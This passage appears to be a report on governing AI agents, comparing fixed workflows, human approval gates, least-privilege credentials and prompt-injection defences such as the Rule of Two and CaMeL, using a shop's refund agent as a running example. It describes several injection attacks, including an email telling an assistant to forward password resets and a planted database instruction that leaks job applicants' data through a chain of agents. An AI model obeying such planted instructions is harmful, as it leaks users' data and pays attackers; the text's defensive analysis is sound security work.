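The engineering version of the cautious view is to use a fixed workflow unless the task needs an agent. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, two engineers at Anthropic, made this case early on in *Building effective agents* (December 2024). They advise developers to look for the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. For many applications, a single call to a model is enough if developers supply relevant documents and examples. Fixed workflows behave predictably, so they suit well-defined tasks. Agents are better for open-ended problems where developers can't predict the number of steps or write the path into code.

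Schluntz and Zhang warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and nothing corrects mistakes, a workflow with three model steps succeeds 94% of the time (0.98³), while an agent that takes 20 steps succeeds 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Real agents correct some of their errors, so the real difference is smaller, but an organisation still needs a reason to accept the extra steps.

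Later guidance from software vendors keeps the principle but also warns against too much caution. Salesforce tells customers that adopting an agent too early adds delay, cost and unpredictability to work that ordinary code could do in milliseconds, and that avoiding agents for too long means missing out on their value. Microsoft suggests combining agents with ordinary code, for instance by having an agent talk to the user and then call a fixed process to update a database. In the shop, an agent could work out from a rambling complaint which order the customer means, then pass the order number to a fixed process that decides whether to pay, using refund rules the agent can't change.

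The engineers judge a task by how predictable it is and the agencies by how much harm it could do, so they can disagree. Running a monthly payroll is critical but predictable, so both would reject an agent. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in a hospital's network is critical and unpredictable, so the engineers would favour an agent and the agencies would forbid one. They may also disagree about refunds. Schluntz and Zhang consider customer support a natural fit for agents and mention refunds as an action that software can carry out.

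### A permanent limit on autonomy

The agencies' caution depends on the current state of testing and standards. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues on ethical grounds for a limit that would remain even if both improved. The paper reviews agent products and research, and considers how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. It finds that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much help an agent can give, but concludes that people also face more risks, including those to privacy, safety and security, as they cede more control.

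Mitchell and colleagues sort systems into five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces output. At the second, it chooses between paths that programmers have written, and at the third, it selects a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it also decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the fifth, the system is "fully autonomous" and writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the fifth level. At the other four, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could cause a breach that developers hadn't foreseen.

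By this definition, the refund agent isn't fully autonomous even if it pays every refund without asking, because it can use only the tools the shop gave it. Feng and colleagues would put the same agent at their highest level. The prohibition is therefore much narrower than the agencies' rule and would allow many agents that do high-risk work. It is also meant to last longer. Some supporters of full autonomy hope a future AI with general abilities could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control, even over such a system.

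The prohibition is less clear for coding agents. The paper's table of levels puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top, but the definition in the text would exempt an agent that runs its code inside preset limits, such as an isolated test machine. The evidence is also limited, because the paper bases its risk ratings on a literature review and reasoning, without data on how often agents at each level cause harm. Its main historical example is from 1980, when US computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. That is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could start a nuclear war, but it is little evidence on whether an agent should handle refunds.

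### What organisations do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that many organisations that use agents already restrict them heavily. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

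About 68% of these systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Only 60 people answered that question, so 68% is about 41 systems. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used structured workflows in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict checks.

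The teams said they accepted these limits to keep their agents reliable and under control. They were less strict about data. 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieve confidential information, and the insurance agent handles medical records. Practice in 2025 therefore matched only half of the agencies' later rule, because organisations limited how far agents could act alone but let many of them read data that the agencies would class as too sensitive.

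The number of steps is a crude measure of risk, since one step can delete a database and fifty can be harmless searches. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, because Pan and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks and events for agent developers, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Because they studied agents that had reached users, their results can't show whether abandoned projects were less cautious. They also didn't compare rates of harm, so the study shows that developers trust short, structured runs, but not that such runs are safer.

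### The cost of doing without agents

Critics of the low-risk rule can point out that the agencies acknowledge at the start of their guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) repeated the point when it announced the guidance. The rule offers little help to an organisation that already relies on an agent for critical work.

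Doing without agents also has drawbacks. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that agents taking several minutes still finished tasks about ten times faster than people, which mattered most where staff were short. Dave Erickson of the software company Elastic told MeriTalk that choosing uses mainly by risk made sense while US federal agencies were finding out whether AI worked. He thinks they can now look more closely at how much tedious work an agent would remove and weigh that against the cost of building and maintaining it. He added that defenders need agents because attackers use them. Elastic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also warned in a November 2026 alert that agent tools let attackers work faster and target more organisations, as Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive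 frameworks*.

The best reply is that widespread use doesn't prove safety, and that the rule applies to tasks rather than whole organisations. A power company can still give an agent low-risk work within a critical function, such as summarising routine fault reports. The alert about attackers is also a weaker argument for powerful defensive agents than it seems. CISA said that attackers' agents use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as before, so ordinary measures such as installing software updates promptly should still help, though defenders have less time to apply them. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says agents have potential for defence, but warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

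This reply still leaves out the harm that the current arrangement causes. Patients at a hospital with a long queue of insurance requests, for example, are already suffering from the delay. Suppose the hospital handles 1,000 requests a month, and an agent would cut the average wait from 30 days to 2 but mishandle one request in 100, while the staff mishandle one in 200. Each month's requests would involve five more mistakes and 28,000 fewer days of waiting. The hospital would have to consider how serious the mistakes were, whether anyone could correct them in time, and how likely the agent was to leak records. The agencies' rule would exclude the agent without that comparison, because medical records are sensitive.

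## The case for human approval of consequential actions

Supporters of human approval would let the shop's agent pay large refunds, or a hospital's agent process insurance requests, as long as a person approves the consequential actions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, sets out this view in detail in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5, released in May and updated in June, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

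IMDA agrees with the cyber security agencies that some tasks don't suit agents and that fixed workflows handle some of them better, but it doesn't confine agents to low-risk work. It tells organisations to assess the risks, limit what the agent can do, and require approval at "significant checkpoints". It considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so organisations have to choose the checkpoints.

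The argument for a human checkpoint is that harm then requires two failures, an error by the agent and a reviewer who misses it. If the agent gets a share *e* of its large refunds wrong, and the clerk catches a share *c* of those errors, the share of wrong refunds that go out is *e*(1 − *c*). With an error rate of 2% and a clerk who catches 80% of the errors, that is 0.4%. A high *c* limits the harm even when *e* is unknown, which matters because the agencies worry that nobody can estimate *e* reliably. A checkpoint also makes an attack harder. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker who took over the agent would also have had to deceive the person approving the payments. However, if reviewers catch almost nothing, the checkpoint only adds delay.

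### Choosing the actions that need approval

IMDA separates factors that make a failure worse from factors that make it more likely. The factors that make it worse are largely those in the ARC rubric, such as sensitive data, access to outside systems and changes that are hard to undo, but IMDA also considers how much error the field tolerates. A failure is more likely if the agent plans its own steps, the task is complex, the system has many interacting parts, or an outside vendor runs the agent. Access to outside systems also makes failure more likely because it exposes the agent to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the agent in content it reads. Unlike the ARC rubric, IMDA doesn't score these factors, so they can't be used to assign an agent to a tier.

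Its criteria for checkpoints are more specific. A person should approve high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median, should also stop the agent. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases. A legal briefing on Mondaq proposes similar "stop points" and adds actions that affect consumers to the list.

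One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, an automation software company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

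Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, which is only partly true. An engineer can reset the password again, but if the agent reset it for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Only the user who made the request confirms the agent's proposal at the time, so an impostor would be confirming their own request.

### One payment at an approval gate

Suppose the shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to £200 and requires human approval for larger ones. A customer writes that her £260 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank. She asks for the refund to go to a new card because she has closed her old account. The agent finds the order, checks the delivery record and asks for approval to send £260 to the new card.

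The request first reaches a gate program, written in ordinary code, which checks it against four triggers:

- **Amount:** the refund exceeds £200, counting any earlier refunds on the same order. Without that last condition, the agent could split the payment into two of £130.
- **Data class:** the action would send personal or payment details to someone outside the shop.
- **Irreversibility:** the shop could not easily get the money back.
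- **Novelty:** the customer has never used this card with the shop.

Either the amount or the new card is enough to stop this payment. The irreversibility trigger needs a minimum amount because every card refund is hard to recover. Taken literally, IMDA's criteria would require approval for a £3 refund. If the shop pays 1,000 refunds a week and each review takes two minutes, reviewing all of them takes more than 33 hours. Reviewing only the 50 above £200 takes an hour and 40 minutes.

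The program saves the request, tells the agent it is pending, and alerts a clerk. IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk, and advises against showing reviewers long logs. The clerk might see the amount, both cards, the price of the order, the customer's photo of the tank, and the reason for the stop. The program should copy the amount and card from the saved request and the price from the order database. If the program relied on the agent's summary, an agent that had misread the case or followed an attacker's instructions could mislead the clerk. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain its actions.

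For a simple action, IMDA thinks it is enough to let the reviewer approve or reject. For a complex plan, it may be more useful to let the reviewer edit, and for a high-risk action the organisation can require a written reason. Here the clerk phones the customer on the number already on file, confirms the new card, notes the call and approves. The program then makes a single payment, using exactly the amount and card the clerk approved. If the agent changes either one afterwards, that counts as a new request.

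The shop also has to decide who may approve the refunds the agent proposes. The customer can't, and the clerk needs to know enough about refunds to spot a bad claim. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent greater permissions than their own. By the same logic, a clerk who may refund only up to £500 should not approve a £900 refund, so the program should send it to a manager.

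IMDA recommends denying an action by default if nobody answers the approval request, or if the action is new and the organisation has no approval rule for it. Denial suits the refund, because the shop can tolerate three days without refunds. The program could wait a day, try a second clerk, then cancel the request and tell a supervisor. Denial is a worse default when a bank's agent asks to block a stolen card, because the thief can keep spending until someone answers. The bank might let the block take effect after a minute without an answer and have a person review it later. The right default depends on how fast harm grows while the request waits, which is part of the criticality rating.

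Instructions don't limit which actions an agent can take, so the shop has to enforce the gate outside the model. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, because safeguards in the prompt "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". The gate program should hold the only credentials that can make large payments, so that the agent can't send the £260 itself, whatever it has read. IMDA also recommends testing restrictions by attempting the actions they are meant to prevent, so the shop should try to get a forbidden payment past the gate before launch.

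### How long an approval lasts

An organisation must also decide whether an approval covers one action or similar ones later. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, has different defaults for different actions, as IMDA reports:

| Action | Default | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and folder listings | No approval | – |
| Change files | Approval | Until the session ends |
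| Run commands on the computer | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the network | Approval | Not stated |
| Use an outside tool | Allowed, asked about or denied, by rule | Extra check when a new tool server first connects |

Longer-lasting approvals spare the engineer repeated questions, but a permanent one lets the agent repeat the action without human review. Tencent partly compensates by checking for suspicious variations. If a developer has permanently allowed a command that downloads a documentation page, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again. Users and organisations can relax the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

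Too many approval requests can tire reviewers. Reviewers can also over-trust an automated system, especially one that has performed reliably, which IMDA calls automation bias. IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise typical failures and tracking how often they reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without checking them.

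The rejection rate alone doesn't show how carefully a clerk reviews refunds. If 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, a careful clerk rejects 2% of them, but so does a clerk who rejects every fiftieth request at random. A low rate may also mean that the agent has improved. To tell these cases apart, the shop would have to check whether a sample of the decisions was correct.

### What EU law requires

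The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, and requires transparency from certain others. High-risk systems include those used in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services (Annex III), and those built into products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). Classification depends on what a system is for and how an organisation uses it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a similar agent that decided who could buy on credit might be.

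*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. *Recital 73*, one of the Act's explanatory notes (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), adds that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in constraints they cannot override. This supports putting an approval gate outside the model.

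Organisations that use such systems have their own duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. IAPP notes that many teams assume an organisational chart is enough to show who is responsible for oversight.

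Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 comes closest in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before an organisation acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, an organisation can choose which actions need approval, who gives it and how long to wait. Article 26 expressly leaves it free to organise oversight within the provider's instructions. Some organisations could comply by monitoring the system and being ready to stop it, if that was proportionate to the risk.

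These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) came into force in July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

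### US federal agencies

*Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget memorandum also known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices that US federal agencies follow for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to credit or housing, health, critical infrastructure, or information the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

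Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, offer people a review or appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. They must also ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", and include a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies decide whether suitable oversight means approving every decision, sampling decisions afterwards, or something else.

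An agency can't avoid these duties just by adding an approver, because AI can count as high-impact with or without human oversight. But if an official relied mainly on other evidence, the agency might argue that the AI's output was no longer a principal basis for the decision. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements in writing, for example if compliance would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

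Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance or stop using the AI. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, still described M-25-21 as the replacement for OMB's earlier memorandum. Private companies such as the shop don't have to follow M-25-21.

### Users' trust in selective approval

Asking for approval only at risky moments saves reviewers time, and one experiment suggests that users may also prefer it. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 450 people in the US. Each participant supplied real personal information, including things they wouldn't want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat about work or a family trip.

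The researchers varied the agent's access to information and its need for approval, which made nine groups of 50. The agent could read all the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none. It needed approval for every message, only for messages in which a second model detected sensitive information, or for none.

When the agent could read everything, participants with selective approval reported less privacy concern than those who approved every message (by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale) and more trust (by 0.49 points). They were not significantly more willing to use the agent again. Full autonomy had no significant effect on any of the three ratings compared with approving every message. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of selective approval to a greater feeling of control, and suggest that constant approval may tire people.

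The benefit depended on the agent having personal data. When it had none, selective approval was associated with about one point more concern than approving every message, according to the paper's regression coefficients (−0.79 + 1.82).

These ratings measure users' attitudes, and the experiment doesn't show what share of the agent's errors each arrangement caught. In the groups with full access, the agent wrote at least one message containing a secret for every participant. Among these participants, 34 of the 50 with selective approval later said the agent's messages had contained sensitive information, compared with 31 of those who approved every message and 29 of those whose agent sent everything itself. But only 28 of the 34 with selective approval had removed any of it, compared with 30 of the 31 who approved every message. By that count, selective approval protected slightly fewer people,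 but the differences are too small to favour either design.

Selective approval also depends on how reliably the system detects when to ask. The detector missed 61 messages, about one in six of those that contained sensitive information. The researchers replaced 11 participants who should have been warned but never received a correct warning, so the results include only people for whom the detector worked at least once. Participants were also protecting their own information, while a clerk at the shop would be protecting a stranger's.

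Limiting what the agent could read affected concern more than changing when it asked for approval. Among participants who approved every message, those whose agent had no access to their secrets were 1.39 points less concerned than those whose agent could read everything.

### What the agent has already read

As with the agent that only drafts replies, a clerk's payment checks don't limit what the refund agent reads. If it opened another customer's file by mistake while handling the coffee machine claim, rejecting the £260 refund would not undo that. The information could also leave through a channel without a gate, for example if the agent included the customer's name in a web search about the fault. A gate on outgoing messages would catch only leaks that the trigger detects and the reviewer notices.

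Tencent's defaults have the same gap, since CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Its sample explanation for a database backup has a related weakness. It addresses damage to the data by telling the user that the command is read-only and won't modify the original, but it doesn't mention who will be able to open the full copy that the command creates. That copy would be the main danger if the database held patient records.

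Agents read far more often than they pay, so requiring approval for every read would create many more requests. If the shop's agent opened 12 records per case and handled 200 cases a day, a clerk would have to review 2,400 requests a day, which would take six hours and 40 minutes at ten seconds each. The clerk would also often have to open a record to judge whether the agent needed it.

IMDA therefore recommends giving agents only the access their task requires, in addition to using approval gates. In a payroll example, the data privacy company Terminal 3 keeps salaries and bank details in a protected part of the hardware and runs the calculations there. The agent receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons for any problems. The human resources director approves each monthly run in advance by setting which records the process may use and the most it may pay. This design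 suits payroll because the agent can do its job without seeing the figures. But a refund agent has to read customers' complaints, which may mention an illness or a divorce.

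## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

Some security engineers trust neither the model nor a busy reviewer, and want safety to come from limits on what an agent can do. They would want the shop to assume that its refund agent will sometimes decide badly, by accident or because an attacker has misled it, and to build the system so that a bad decision does little harm. The agent could then work alone within those limits.

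### Prompt injection

The engineers' main worry about the model is prompt injection. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools return as one continuous text. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably identify which instructions in that text come from someone entitled to give them. In his example, a stranger emails an assistant, claiming that its owner wants password reset messages forwarded to the stranger and then deleted. An assistant that can read, send and delete email might do it.

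Willison, a programmer, named the attack after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form field and a badly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, so any content an outsider could have written is untrusted input. For the refund agent, that includes every complaint, every photo and the courier's delivery notes.

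Developers can train or instruct a model to resist malicious instructions, add filters that look for malicious text, or ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes all of these as useful but unreliable, because training and filters offer no guarantees and tired users approve unsafe actions. Willison notes that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can easily send the shop 20 differently worded complaints. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

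Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more hopeful about designing the whole system so that it could stay secure even when an attacker fools the model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a test that developers can apply to a design. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties within one session:

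- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

A new session starts with an empty context, so nothing the agent read earlier can influence it. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

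Meta credits Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The trifecta describes data theft, but Meta's version also covers sabotage, because an attacker can get an agent to delete a company's database without sending anything out.

Under the rule, the data sensitivity rating helps determine whether an agent has the second property, and the mission criticality rating helps determine which systems count as sensitive. Meta doesn't set a threshold for "sensitive", so the shop would have to choose one, perhaps a NIST rating of moderate or above.

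An agent with a high rating can still be used under Meta's approach, whereas the cyber security agencies' guidance would rule it out. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes a company's live systems with few human checks. It has the second and third properties, so its developers remove the first by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it.

### One email agent, three ways to restrict it

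Meta's main example is an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new messages, looks things up in the rest of the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so an attacker could send a spam email instructing it to collect private messages and send them back. Suppose the shop's manager uses Email-Bot and wants to remove one property.

She could remove untrusted input by letting Email-Bot read only messages from people she trusts. This would block spam, but it would also block a complaint from a customer or an offer from a new supplier, which are probably the messages she most wants help with. The protection would also be incomplete, because a trusted colleague might forward a malicious message or lose control of an account.

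Removing access to private data is harder for an email assistant. Meta suggests running it in a test environment, but that is little use to a manager who has real mail to answer. She could instead give Email-Bot a separate mailbox for public enquiries. It could then reply to them, but without access to anything she had previously agreed with the senders. Customers would also include personal details in their enquiries, so Email-Bot would need a new session for each customer to prevent one from extracting another's address.

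The third option is to let Email-Bot read everything but restrict what it sends. It could write freely to trusted recipients, while the manager checked drafts to anyone else. Checking drafts would take her time, particularly if she listens to them on her phone instead of reading them at a desk. She would also have to stop Email-Bot from deleting or moving messages, since an attacker might use it to hide an urgent warning from her.

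Restricting what the assistant can send out keeps most of its usefulness, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out two gaps. An attacker could have the assistant write to one of the user's colleagues, who is a trusted recipient, and ask them to approve something dangerous. An attacker could also use an injected instruction to hide stolen data in a draft as invisible characters, which even a careful reviewer might miss.

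The refund agent has all three properties too, since it reads complaints, opens customer records and pays out money. It couldn't do its job without all three, but the shop could narrow the third, as Email-Bot's list of trusted recipients does. If the payment system accepted refunds only to the card that paid for the order, an injected instruction couldn't send money to a thief. A customer could still inject an instruction to get an undeserved refund, and a customer who had closed her card account would need a clerk to arrange the refund.

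### Keeping untrusted text away from permissions

A read-only agent is the simplest architecture that satisfies the rule. Records pass from the database to the model, the model's answer goes to the person who asked, and no tool can change or send anything. Developers have to apply the restriction strictly. Willison warns that loading an image from the web, or offering the user a link to click, can pass stolen information to an attacker, because the web address can contain the information.

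Agents that take actions need more elaborate designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six that deliberately prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. They doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent with current models, so they advise organisations to build agents for particular applications. They assess the designs by reasoning through ten case studies, but don't measure how often attacks succeed.

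In the most restrictive design, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to her last order. The result goes to the customer and never returns to the model, so nothing in the data can mislead it. But the developers have to anticipate every request, and the agent loses most of a language model's flexibility.

A less restrictive design has the agent plan before it reads any data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the model first commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address. The system then opens the calendar and puts its entries in the body of the email. A malicious entry can't add a step or a recipient, though it can change what the boss reads. The design is weaker when the planned steps are powerful. If an agent plans to find and move files, a malicious file might still determine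 which ones it moves, and an attacker could have confidential documents moved to a public drive.

Planning first also prevents the agent from reacting to what it finds. If the refund agent found that the courier had delivered a parcel to the wrong street, it couldn't contact the courier unless its plan already allowed it.

Other designs separate the model that reads untrusted text from the one that holds permissions. Willison proposed a "privileged" model, which plans and calls tools, and a "quarantined" model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the privileged model needs an email address from a customer's message, it has the quarantined model find the address, and an ordinary program stores the result under a label. The privileged model then calls the email tool with that label, and the program fills in the address without showing it to the privileged model. Instructions hidden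 in the message therefore never reach the model that can act on them, though they can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address.

When an agent handles many documents, developers can give each one to its own isolated model and accept only a narrow answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can cause its model to mislabel it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other documents.

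The last of the six designs deals with malicious users. A customer might ask for the price of a car and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply.

### How CaMeL would handle a refund

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the idea of two models furthest. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". In the shop, it could work like this:

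1. The privileged model reads the shop's instruction to settle a claim, along with descriptions of the available tools. It doesn't see the complaint. It writes a short program that fetches the order, classifies the complaint, and refunds the original card if the item was damaged and cost less than £50.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the order and the complaint.
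3. The quarantined model reads the complaint and returns a value, such as "damaged".
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the shop's policies, and allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on verifying such programs, explains that the tags are there because an attacker might corrupt the data in a step even when the step itself is correct. If the customer's address were tagged so that only the customer and the courier could read it, the interpreter would refuse to email it to anyone else.

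*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports this kind of design with a mathematical proof that, in a formal language for describing agents, changes to data labelled untrusted can't influence any value that tests as trusted. The guarantee depends on correct labels. If a developer labelled a supplier's web page as trusted, the proof would offer no protection against instructions on that page.

If a complaint contained a hidden instruction to pay a different card, CaMeL would not follow it, because the program has no step for that. But the complaint could still cause the quarantined model to return "damaged" for an intact kettle, and the program would then pay. A customer could get the same payment by lying about the damage.

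### What the protection costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They adapted an existing benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. They also built multi-CaMeL, an extended version of CaMeL that controls what agents pass to each other. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

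| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low figure for Flash Lite probably doesn't mean that it resists attacks well. It completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks without CaMeL, so it may have failed at many of the attackers' tasks too.

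On a second benchmark of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models tested, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points, or about 15 of the 112 tasks. With Multi-CaMeL, those two models lost less than one additional point. Some tasks failed because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. Developers also had to document the format of each tool's output in advance so the program could process it.

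No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so CaMeL seems hardly worth using for an organisation that relies on that model. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. The result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and in a large study, attackers who adapted their methods fooled every leading model tested. Even for this benchmark, zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, or one in 250.

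The two ratings can help an organisation decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile. A shop whose agent reads only stock levels loses little if an attack succeeds, so it has no good reason to give up 13 points of usefulness. A hospital agent that can open thousands of patient records might leak them all in a single attack. The hospital could reasonably accept more failed tasks, provided staff could complete them in time.

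### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL all exploited the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with three agents, one that reads a database, one that sends notifications and one that coordinates the other two. A user asks them to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, over Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

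The database agent and the coordinating agent both treat the planted text as data, so neither changes its plan. But the coordinating agent copies the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as an instruction from its user and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. The system leaks the data even though each agent has followed CaMeL's rules.

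Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The shop would face the same problem if its refund agent passed customers' words to a second agent that wrote to couriers. The shop would then have to review both agents together, even if each had passed a review alone.

### Credentials tied to a task

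All these designs assume that the agent holds only the permissions its developers intended. The underlying security principle, least privilege, is to give software only the access its task needs. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's staff, describes several common shortcuts that violate this principle. People share their own passwords with agents, so nobody can tell later whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived access keys, which often give access to an entire service and work for anyone who finds them.

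The post recommends giving every agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, and narrow credentials that expire quickly. For example, when a claim arrives, an ordinary program could look up the order and issue the refund agent a token that permits one refund of up to £40 on that order within ten minutes. The agent presents the token to the payment system, which rejects any request the token doesn't cover. A thief who copied the token could do little with it. Existing standards can also tie a token to the software that received it, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. As at the approval gate, the program must take the amount from the order record, not from the agent.

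NIST is still working out how to apply these standards to agents. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate them inside organisations, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments but no practical guide yet. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is the page's term for AI, short for "super intelligence".)

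Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. This question matters more for an agent that diagnoses unfamiliar faults in a hospital's network than for one that handles refunds, where the shop can list the necessary actions. With too little access, the hospital's agent can't find the fault, but enough access for every possible fault is far more than it needs on most days. They also ask how to rate data that an agent has combined from several sources, which the federal ratings leave to human judgement.

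### The AWS matrix and its critic

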